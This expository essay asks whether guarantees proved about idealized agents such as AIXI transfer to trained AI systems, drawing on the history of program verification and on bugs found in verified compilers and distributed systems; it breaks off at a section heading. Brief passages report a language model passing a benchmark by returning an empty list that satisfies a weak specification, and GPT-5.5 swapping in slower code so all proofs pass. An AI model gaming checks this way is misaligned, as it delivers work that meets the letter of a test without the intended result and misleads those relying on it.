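# Can guarantees proved about idealized agents transfer to engineered AI systems?

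## What a proof about a program and a proof about an agent each establish

Computer scientists prove theorems about programs, and AI theorists prove theorems about agents. In both fields, a guarantee is a proved statement that some property holds whenever the stated assumptions hold. The theorem is about a mathematical object, but the people who rely on it care about a physical machine. The debate over this gap for programs dates to 1979 and has included the philosopher James Fetzer and the logician Jon Barwise. For agents, the gap matters to AI safety. Theorists have proved many results about idealized agents, which are defined mathematically and usually have unlimited computation or perfect optimization. Companies deploy learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training a neural network rather than from instructions a programmer wrote.

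### Proving a program correct

A proof about a program starts from a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should do or avoid. A specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which describes the result it must then deliver. The proof also requires a mathematical model of the machine, which defines what each instruction does to memory. It proceeds by logical steps from the precondition, through the instructions, to the postcondition. In modern work, a program called a proof checker verifies that every step follows the rules of logic. Computer scientists call the whole process formal verification.

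The British computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed the usual notation in 1969. It puts the precondition, the program and the postcondition side by side:

$$\{x \ge 0\}\quad y := x + 1\quad \{y > 0\}$$

The program in the middle stores the value of x + 1 in y. Hoare's rule for assignment replaces y with x + 1 in the postcondition to get the condition that must hold beforehand, which is x + 1 > 0. If x is at least 0, then x + 1 is at least 1, so the precondition is enough and the proof is complete. It covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

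The proof covers these inputs in a model where integers have no upper limit. A typical processor may store an integer in 32 bits, where the largest signed value is 2,147,483,647. Adding one to it normally wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which is not greater than 0. The proof is correct for its model, but the model doesn't match this processor. If the model uses 32-bit arithmetic instead, the proof fails until the precondition excludes 2,147,483,647.

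Hoare's notation in its basic form expresses only partial correctness, which means that the program's result is correct if the program finishes. Total correctness requires a separate proof that every run finishes.

### Specifications that miss the intention

Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers and writes the postcondition "the output is in order". A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A proof checker will accept a proof that the program meets the postcondition, even though the postcondition states only half of what the programmer meant. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives the full condition, written for the proof checker Rocq. It requires that, for every list, the output be in increasing order and be a permutation of the input, meaning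 the same elements in some arrangement. The permutation requirement rules out returning the empty list unless the input is also empty.

The same fault occurs in specifications that were not written to illustrate it. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write programs together with proofs. One specification was for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the output to be in order and, for every number x, that x is in the output exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model submitted a program that always returns the empty list, and the checker accepted the proof. When the output is empty, both sides of "exactly when" are false for every x, so the condition holds. Any ordered selection from the input without duplicates would also have passed. The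 researchers read a random sample of the successful solutions, five for each language and source of problems, and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from one formal language to another.

A specification can also be correct but omit something users need. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verifying whole software repositories, includes an example in which the language model GPT-5.5 worked on a library for keeping data in sorted order. The original code used bisection, which finds a position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list and is awkward to write proofs about. When GPT-5.5 had to supply only the proofs, it proved 24 of the 49 specifications. When it was free to write its own code, it switched to checking the list one element at a time and proved all 49. This code was slower, but it met every specification because they covered only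 inputs and outputs, not speed.

### What a program proof takes for granted

The trusted base of a proof is everything that the proof assumes to be correct without proving it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually frank list of such assumptions. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory and hardware for all other programs, and its developers proved its C code correct. They assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (the figure is for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They assume that the hardware works as its makers describe, and that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. They also assume that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker checked this proof properly, though they regard errors there as much less likely. On some processors, they no longer need to assume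 that the compiler turns C into machine instructions correctly, because an automatic tool now verifies its output.

The developers acknowledge that one assumption on the list is false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could escape. The model omits timing, and an attacker may learn something from how long an operation takes. The proof therefore rules out leaks only through the channels in the model.

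Trusting a short list of assumptions is much better than trusting many thousands of lines of code. But any such list includes assumptions about the physical world. For example, a proof about C code can't rule out a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Engineers have to support those assumptions with other kinds of evidence.

### The agent model

Theorems about agents usually begin with an agent and an environment that interact in a loop. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the standard definitions. At each time step t, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions would be motor movements and network messages, and the observations would be camera and sensor data. The reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot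 has reached a goal.

The history is the full record of past actions and percepts. A policy is a function that maps every possible history to probabilities for the next action, so it specifies how the agent would act in every situation, including those that never come up. An environment is a similar function that maps a history and an action to probabilities for the next percept.

The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on:

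$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma_k$ is its discount weight. The weights have a finite sum, which keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite. $\Gamma_t$ is the total of the weights from step $t$ onwards, and dividing by it keeps every value between 0 and 1. A common choice is $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ with a fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as a reward now.

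A policy is optimal in an environment if it attains the highest possible value after every history. This is what theorists mean by a perfect optimizer. The reward plays the same role as a program's specification and has the same weakness. An agent can be optimal for a badly chosen reward, just as the sorting program that returns an empty list can satisfy a badly chosen specification.

The agent in the model is also separate from its environment, and the two exchange only actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It suits a chess program, but a real-world agent is part of its environment and runs on hardware inside it.

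### AIXI

An agent can follow the optimal policy for an environment only if it knows which environment it is in. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent for the case where it does not know. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simple ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line, for an agent that lives for m steps and has reached step k:

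$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that represents one hypothesis about the environment, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum includes every program that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This weighting is called the universal prior. A program that is ten bits longer starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when their output disagrees with what it has seen.

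The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the final step, m. The alternating "max" and "sum" signs represent AIXI's planning, which looks ahead all the way to that step. AIXI takes the best action at each of its own future moves and averages over the possible percepts at each of the environment's moves, much as a chess program looks ahead by alternating between the two players.

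The length of a program depends on the language that U reads, so each choice of U defines a different AIXI, and the choice affects what theorists can prove about it. AIXI is defined mathematically but is not an algorithm, because no computer can work out the sum over all programs. Leike proved the stronger result that even a procedure that can revise its answer any number of times will not always settle on AIXI's choice.

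### Agents that fall short of the ideal

Theorists have two main ways to relax the requirement that an agent be perfectly optimal. The first allows a small shortfall in value. In Leike's definition, a policy is epsilon-optimal in an environment if, after every history, its value is less than epsilon below the best possible. An agent with such a policy is an epsilon-optimizer. With this relaxation, some approximations to AIXI can be computed by a procedure that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles, although it may not indicate when it has settled.

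The words "after every history" matter in that definition because an agent can come within epsilon of the best value at the start and still act badly later. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in one run out of a thousand. Since values lie between 0 and 1, getting no reward in that situation lowers the agent's starting value by at most 0.001. A bound of 0.01 on the shortfall at the start therefore puts no limit on what the agent does in that situation.

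The second way takes the limits of the machine into account. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian objected that no real program can achieve perfect rationality. They defined a perfectly rational agent as one that implements the best possible function from percepts to actions, but computing which action to choose takes time. Their example is chess under tournament rules on a personal computer. A program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it would run out of time long before then and lose the game.

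Russell and Subramanian proposed to optimize over programs instead. For a machine M, a set of programs $\mathcal{L}_M$ that can run on it, and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

where V is the expected utility of running program l on M. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score at tournament chess. So a bounded-optimal agent always exists for such a machine, though Russell and Subramanian did not say which program it was for chess. They did find it for simpler cases. Take a mail-sorting machine that has to route each letter before a known deadline, and that can choose among several procedures for reading the address. They proved that the best program runs a single procedure, the most accurate one that finishes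 in time. If the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and the slower ones are more accurate, then with a deadline of 6 seconds the machine should run the 5-second one and nothing else.

In their account, the utility function is the designer's measure of how well things went. It lies outside the agent, and the program need not represent it. A theorem that an agent maximizes utility may therefore not establish whether the agent has goals in any internal sense.

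### Learned systems and the meaning of transfer

Developers build today's AI systems differently, as *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a large neural network so that it predicts human-generated data, mostly text, as well as possible. Several rounds of fine-tuning follow, many of which use reinforcement learning, in which the system receives scores for its attempts at tasks and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over the past year, these later stages have begun to match or overtake pretraining in computing power. The developers then freeze the parameters and release the system.

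Part of the agent model fits such a system easily. Its actions are the pieces of text it produces and the software tools it calls, and its observations are the users' messages and the tools' replies. The frozen network is a kind of policy, since it turns the text so far into probabilities for the next piece. But other parts of the model have no obvious counterpart. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the parameters, but the system normally receives no reward after release. Nobody writes a prior over environments or a discount function into the network, and its program has no step that calculates the expected reward of each action and picks the action with the highest.

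A less visible counterpart could still exist. Genewein and colleagues point out that one can view pretraining as a resource-bounded approximation to universal compression, which is closely related to prediction with the universal prior. They leave open how far fine-tuned models have learned to make decisions as the theory describes, and say a significant gap remains between AIXI and current practice.

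A guarantee *transfers* to a real system when its proof gives good, though not necessarily conclusive, reason to expect the property in that system. The small proof about x + 1 transfers to a working 32-bit processor for every input but the largest. If a learned system behaved as a theorem about AIXI predicts, but for unrelated reasons, the guarantee would not transfer, because the proof would give no grounds for expecting that behaviour to continue.

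A program proof has an advantage over an agent proof because it is about the actual text of the program. seL4's theorem, for example, is about the same C code that its users compile and run. Whether the theorem holds on the machine then depends only on the trusted base, whose contents people can list and inspect one by one. A trained network has no such tie to the agent in a theorem, because nobody derived the network from that agent. People have built programs from AIXI's formula, and Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But the large systems now in use did not come from that line of work. Anyone who applies a theorem about an idealized agent to one of these systems has to argue separately that the network resembles the agent in the ways the proof depends on.

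## The dispute over whether program proofs say anything about real computers

Tony Hoare looked forward to a time when people would establish the correctness of a program, its compiler and its hardware with mathematical certainty, so that only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence in the results (quoted in Rapaport 2012, *Can Programs Be Verified?*). Critics replied that no proof could give this kind of confidence, and the defenders of proof had to work out what it could give instead. Most of their arguments apply to any theorem that people want to use outside mathematics, including theorems about agents.

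### Why people believe proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If readers find it interesting, they restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other proofs. They find mistakes along the way, though this can take years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In another case, an American and a Japanese group proved contradictory results about the same topological object, exchanged proofs, and could not find an error in each other's work. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group had obtained the American result by another route.

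De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs get none of this attention. The proof for even a small program can run to dozens of pages and contains no ideas a reader would want to borrow, so nobody reads it or finds its mistakes. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer could only take the message on faith. They also doubted that anyone could build such a verifier for real programs.

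The journal printed a page of congratulations and some sharp replies. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Lamport, Maurer and others, 1979), Leslie Lamport compared a program without a correctness argument to a conjecture, which may be true but which no mathematician would accept on the basis of a few examples. W. D. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers, which programmers trust without reading the resulting machine code. De Millo and colleagues answered that both men were confusing algorithms with programs, and that people enjoy studying an 11-line sorting program but not the report-writing code inside an accounting package.

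On this point, Maurer's comparison has held up better. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, list theorems, including the four-colour theorem, that proof checkers had confirmed by then in formal proofs of 30,000 to 75,000 lines. They also report that referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and said they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. A proof checker doesn't become less careful when a proof is long and tedious. Because one checker is used for a great many proofs, it also gets the repeated use and scrutiny that each separate program proof lacks. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because a checker doesn't check whether it is the statement they needed.

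### Specifications that are long and keep changing

De Millo and colleagues thought this reading would be hard for real software. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which used more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. Specifications of this size are about as long as the programs they describe and may change daily.

They also raised the logical objection that no formal proof can cover the step from people's informal requirements for a program to the formal program itself. They added that a proof is most valuable when the specification and the program have independent origins. In practice, when the two disagree, programmers adjust both until they match, so the same error can end up in both.

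Maurer accepted much of this. He distinguished program correctness (the program meets its specification) from specification correctness (the specification is what the users wanted). Only program correctness can be proved, and he said that specification errors are usually more numerous than program errors. He expected a verified program to fail the way a union works to rule, by following every instruction literally. For example, it might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it.

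In the same set of letters, Richard Hill of A.C. Nielsen in Switzerland cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations, which spent 48% of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Of that time, 40% went to enhancements users asked for, and only 17% to emergency fixes and routine debugging. This suggests that fixing code that departed from its specification was a fairly small part of the work. The survey doesn't measure specification errors directly, though, since users also ask for new things when the old specification was right.

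De Millo and colleagues feared that a proof could even make a system more dangerous, because designers who believe a program cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, which makes any failure massive. They cited the design notes for Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs. Its designers had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have none. This objection concerns how people use a proof, and designers can avoid the danger by keeping the safeguards.

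### Small changes with large effects

De Millo and colleagues pointed out that changing one line of a program, or even one bit, can wreck it, while a much larger change may make no visible difference. Programs therefore lack a property that engineers often rely on, which is that small errors have small effects. If a beam is 1% weaker than planned, for example, the bridge is usually only a little weaker. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof about one program gives no reason to believe anything about another, even if the two differ by a single line, and that proofs about small algorithms will not combine into a proof about a large system.

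Maurer agreed that a careless change can ruin a correct program, but he denied that the conclusions follow. A programmer who makes a deliberate change can keep most of the old proof, because every unchanged subroutine still meets its specification. A program with a main part and n subroutines can be proved correct by combining n + 1 proofs, and the proof of the main part can assume that the subroutines meet their specifications. He admitted that some programming language features made this harder.

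Maurer was right about how much work it takes to prove a new theorem after a known change, but his reply does not help when the real system differs from the model and nobody has noticed. The program from the previous section that computes x + 1 shows how large the resulting error can be. A 32-bit processor agrees with ideal arithmetic on all but one of its roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs, and on that one its answer is wrong by about 4.3 billion. So a model can be right in nearly every case and still give no limit on the size of the error in the case it misses. The same problem arises for theorems about agents that are only approximately optimal.

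### The Moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat were doubtful, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising Moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

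*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a physicians' congress on preventing nuclear war, opened with this incident. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued that even a proof of the system's correctness would probably not have helped. A computer acts according to a model of the world, and a model has to leave things out to be usable. But the computer's actions take place in the real world, which includes everything the model omitted. Some traffic lights, for instance, detect waiting vehicles by their metal, and a cyclist may wait a long time because a bicycle contains too little.

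Smith argues that a proof of correctness compares two descriptions, the program and the specification, which the designers write in terms of the same model. The proof can show that the descriptions agree, but it cannot show whether the model matches the world. The Moon was missing from the model, so it would have been missing from both the specification and the program, and the two could still have agreed perfectly. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

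Two of his examples show why it is hard to close the gap by writing a longer specification. In the first, a program meant to factor a number C must return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, and the program can now return −1 and −14. The second is a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees. The refrigerator will break the contract if a customer puts a working toaster inside it or unplugs it. The manufacturer could reasonably blame the customer, but would need a specification of proper use to prove it, and no such specification can list everything.

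A simulation does not solve the problem either, because its builders also work from a model and may leave out the same things. Smith concluded that a system has to be shown to work over time in the place where people will use it, and he hoped that a missile-defence system would never be tested this way.

His description of what a proof covers is correct, even for the most modern proof checkers. Proofs are still useful, as he acknowledged. Designers must write down their model to attempt one, and this often exposes mistakes before the proof is finished. If the designers at Thule had had to list everything that could return a strong radar echo, somebody might have thought of the Moon, but writing down a model does not guarantee that anyone will notice what is missing.

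### Fetzer's argument from physical causes

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made the more general claim that program verification could not be a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, even in theory. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures. A program in this sense is part of a physical machine and makes things happen. Logic can establish facts about an algorithm with certainty, but people can know how a physical machine will behave only through experience, which always leaves some doubt.

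Many computer scientists were furious. Barwise's 1989 article for mathematicians, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, describes letters that accused Fetzer of knowing nothing about the field and the editor of acting irresponsibly. It also describes the more thoughtful replies.

William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young restated Fetzer's argument in three steps. The first was that program verification aims to guarantee a program's performance by mathematical means, the second that this is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for the programs that machines do execute, and the third that the search for guarantees therefore has little to offer and may do harm. Fetzer accepted this summary, provided the first step described what supporters of verification believed. Bevier, Smith and Young denied that it did. They considered verification a physical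 science that aims to predict very accurately how programs will behave on computers. They also argued that if a model is detailed enough, down to the individual logic gates, the gap between the model and the machine is too small to matter. A physical gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they argued that anyone who denied that the two were usefully related would have to give up physics as well.

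The editor then asked John Dobson and Brian Randell for an assessment, and they criticized both sides. They thought supporters had oversold verification and Fetzer had confused the reasons why something is true with the reasons for believing it. A proof is evidence that a machine will work, though it does not cause the machine to work. Nothing can prove the hypothesis that a program will run correctly, and a single failure can refute it, but a proof can rule out certain kinds of error.

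Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make us certain how a real computer will behave. But this is equally true of a machine that fails once in ten runs and one that fails once in ten billion, so it is of very little use to an engineer. People who rely on a proof need to know how much doubt remains and where it comes from.

### Barwise on applied mathematics

Barwise thought the defenders had conceded too much by calling verification a science instead of mathematics. He saw it as applied mathematics, which clearly works in other fields, and described two ways it works.

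In the axiomatic method, people state assumptions about the things themselves and derive consequences from them. Euclidean geometry is the standard example. Lines and triangles exist, at least approximately, and the axioms are close to true of them. If the axioms are exactly true, so are the theorems. If the axioms are only approximately true, the theorems are too, provided that the world is, in Barwise's words, "continuous enough". Geometry usually meets this condition. For example, someone who measures both sides of a rectangular field 1% too long will calculate an area about 2% too large.

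In the modelling method, which is more common, people build a model of the real thing out of numbers, sets or functions and prove theorems about the model. These theorems are true of the model whatever the world is like. They correspond to facts about the world only if the model's important features match those of the real thing, at least in the normal circumstances where people will use the model. Barwise regarded the two methods as ends of a continuum, and many applications contain some of each.

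Both methods depend on a condition that usually can't be proved mathematically, either that the axioms are close to true or that the model fits. But people can have good evidence that the condition holds. Sometimes they understand the thing well because they built it, as with a computer. More often, the model's predictions have been successful.

Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Mathematicians routinely identify the two while they look for a proof, because their intuitions about the real thing guide them. This is harmless if they remember the difference once the proof is finished. Barwise thought that verification researchers often forgot it and wrote as if they had proved theorems about physical computers. He also pointed out that Fetzer had committed the same fallacy by assuming that a real proof is a sequence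 of formulas obeying fixed rules, which is the logicians' model of a proof. Mathematicians wrote proofs for thousands of years before that model existed. They often prove one case and remark that the others follow by symmetry, and Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for this.

A 1990 exchange between Barwise and the mathematician Richard Dudley shows how easily the confusion arises. Barwise had quoted Hoare's statement that people can deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Dudley complained that the quotation left out the phrase "in any given environment". Barwise admitted the omission but replied that "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings of a running program or a mathematical object that represents them. Fetzer is right that the deduction is impossible if the word has its physical meaning, but it is possible if the word means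 the mathematical object. Its usefulness then depends on how well the object represents the physical surroundings.

Barwise judged that models of computers fit better than most models in applied mathematics. He did not discuss the continuity argument of De Millo and colleagues, although his own condition makes it important. Part of the answer is that a logic gate treats every voltage within a certain range as a 1, so small physical variations disappear instead of building up. As long as the hardware stays within its limits, the model is exactly right and does not depend on the world being continuous, but outside those limits it can fail abruptly.

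Barwise was much less confident about what he called *computer system correctness*. Program correctness means that a program carries out a given algorithm when it runs on a given machine. Computer system correctness means that the machine carries out the intended task in the real world. This also requires the right algorithm for the task, which depends on a model of the surroundings and the users. A good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her wishes and how quickly she can handle a mouse. Barwise thought that modelling a computer or the solar system was easy in comparison. Many so-called bugs, such as the false alarm at Thule, are situations that the designers did not anticipate. Engineers can normally correct a model after a failure, but they may not get the chance with a missile-defence system.

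### What Cohn had proved about VIPER

During these years a British microprocessor called VIPER went on sale as a verified chip. W. J. Cullyer, C. Pygott and J. Kershaw had designed it at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, part of the Ministry of Defence, for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. They kept it simple so that others could analyse it. It had few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stopped if it detected an error. Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, carried out the formal proofs and explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) how much the word "verified" covered.

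The designers had planned to write a series of increasingly detailed descriptions and to prove that each one correctly implemented the one before it.

| Description of VIPER | What it contains | What Cohn had proved |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction on the memory and the visible registers | Nothing to prove, since this is the standard for the rest |
| Major-state model | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | It agrees with the top level |
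| Block model | Units such as the decoder, the arithmetic unit and the memory, with the signals between them | How the model behaves, but not that this agrees with the top level |
| Gate-level circuit | The individual logic gates | Nothing, since it lay outside the project |

The completed proof about the major-state model did not show that VIPER could add, because the model and the top-level specification represented the arithmetic unit by the same expression, which the proof never had to evaluate. The specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond in time, so no proof against it could cover these events. Cohn had to assume that they did not occur while the chip was processing an instruction.

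The work revealed minor errors in the top-level specification and the major-state model. The chips did not have these errors, but this was not reassuring, because the manufacturers were already making the chips when Cohn's work on the major-state model began and had apparently used different design documents. The proofs were about models that had only an informal connection with the product. Cohn also had to translate part of the block model from a diagram, which took some guesswork, and in her first version she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty description and later found the mistake by chance inspection.

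Brock and Hunt (1991) examined the larger claim that the gate-level design provably implemented the top-level specification, and found insufficient evidence for it despite the great effort put into the project. The problem was that a buyer who read only the word "verified" could not know which two descriptions a theorem compared or what it assumed, not that Cohn's theorems were false.

### Later views

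In 2019 a colleague of the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis wanted to leave the paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis out of a collection of classics for "polemical overreach". In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) admitted to mixed feelings about the paper but defended two of its points. The first is that a good proof explains why something is true. When Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, others understood her proof within days, and within a week they and Viazovska had extended it to 24 dimensions. Hales's proof for three dimensions, by contrast, had needed a formal check to remove doubts about it. The second point is the question of who proves that the specification is correct.

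A theorem can be useful for safety without being illuminating. But understanding its proof helps someone apply it to a real system, because a reader who knows where each assumption is used can tell which departures from the model would break the argument. If the proof is formal, one can also test this more crudely by deleting an assumption and seeing whether the proof checker still accepts the proof.

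Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist, signed one of the letters against Fetzer in 1989. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) argued that Fetzer's objection works only against people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. He wrote that all of physics consists of theorems about models, yet E = mc² has had dramatic effects in the real world. He preferred Cohn's criticism, which addressed particular exaggerated claims.

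Paulson also asked Gerwin Klein what the developers of the verified kernel seL4 still test. They test the code that the proof assumes to be correct, the configurations that the proof does not cover, the kernel's speed, and its interaction with other software. They even test verified code, to confirm that its specification describes what they intended. These tests address the gaps that the critics identified.

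Testing also has a serious limit, which Paulson illustrates with a car. After a short drive, an experienced motorist can predict how an ordinary car will handle a steep hill. A computer is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Here the continuity argument favours proof, because neighbouring inputs can give completely different results. A successful test is therefore weak evidence about the inputs nobody tried, whereas a proof covers all the inputs in its model.

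### Four questions to ask about any theorem

The dispute leaves four questions for anyone who wants to rely on a theorem about a program or an agent, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **Is the proof right?** A proof checker can answer this almost completely. Many theorems about idealized agents have only proofs written for human readers, and for these the social process of De Millo and colleagues still matters. It makes a difference whether other researchers have worked through the proof and built on it.

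2. **Is the specification what we want?** No proof can settle this. People can look for unwanted ways to satisfy the specification, such as answering 1 and 14, and can test whether the results are what they had in mind. For an agent, this means looking for behaviour that earns a high reward and that nobody wanted.

3. **Does the model fit the system?** With a processor, engineers can compare the model with a design that they drew up themselves, although VIPER shows that they must make sure it is the same design. A trained network has no such design, so the evidence has to come from the training process or from the network itself.

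4. **Does the model fit the system's surroundings?** Program proofs often leave the surroundings out. Theorems about agents include an environment, or a whole class of environments, so here one can at least read the assumption in the theorem. One must then judge whether the place where the system will work belongs to that class, including its users and anything as unexpected as a rising Moon.

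## How verified software has fared in practice

When De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made their case in 1979, there was hardly any verified software to test. Programmers have since proved compilers, operating-system kernels and data stores correct, and others have spent years looking for faults in them. Each fault they found bears on one of the four questions from the previous section: whether the proof is right, whether the specification is what people want, whether the model fits the system, and whether the model fits the system's surroundings.

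### A verified compiler under random testing

CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C, has a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers, including the widely used GCC and LLVM, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*.

Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. Each test program needs a single correct output, but the C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds where the compiler may choose what to do. Csmith works around all of these. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, they looked for a bug in that compiler. This method would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce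 the same wrong output.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that three years of testing found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested, including at first the verified compiler CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One test function checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that is always 0 or 1. This is true, but CompCert's code evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and was not covered by the proof. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on numbers that have to fit into a 16-bit field. As a result, CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, when the lowest number the field can hold is −32,768. The assembler, a separate program that carries out the last step of translation,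 rejected the instruction.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to these reports. Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert and could find no wrong-code errors in the new version. They found bugs in the middle end, the part that optimizes the program, of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's middle end, which had a proof.

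Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or function pointers, so the six CPU-years of testing provide little evidence about those parts of C. Ordinary testing also greatly improved the unverified compilers. The crash rates of GCC and LLVM fell at least a thousandfold over the versions that Yang and colleagues compared. John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later said that people could gain confidence in CompCert either by checking details, such as whether the formal descriptions of C and the processor are right, or by using a different approach, such as comparing its results with those of other compilers.

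### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several computers so that it can keep running when one of them fails. The computers stay in agreement by following a protocol, which is hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and used a fuzzer, a program that subjects a system to unusual inputs and events, in this case duplicated network packets and failed disk operations.

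"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer erased the old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but it sent updates by UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data.

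Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar, where a check meant to detect inconsistent data could never fail.

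The last three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. One tool failed to detect the automatic prover's crash message, so it reported success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover crashed every time, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems, but found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems used in production. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. But their explanation for finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is convincing. A proved component can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake in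 the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it, whereas a single mistake is enough to cause a bug in the shim layer.

One of the eleven shim-layer bugs is a borderline case, because the function that failed came directly from proved code. If a Verdi server came back online more than 500,000 requests behind, this function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The proof covered what the function returns but not how much memory it needs.

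### seL4 since 2009

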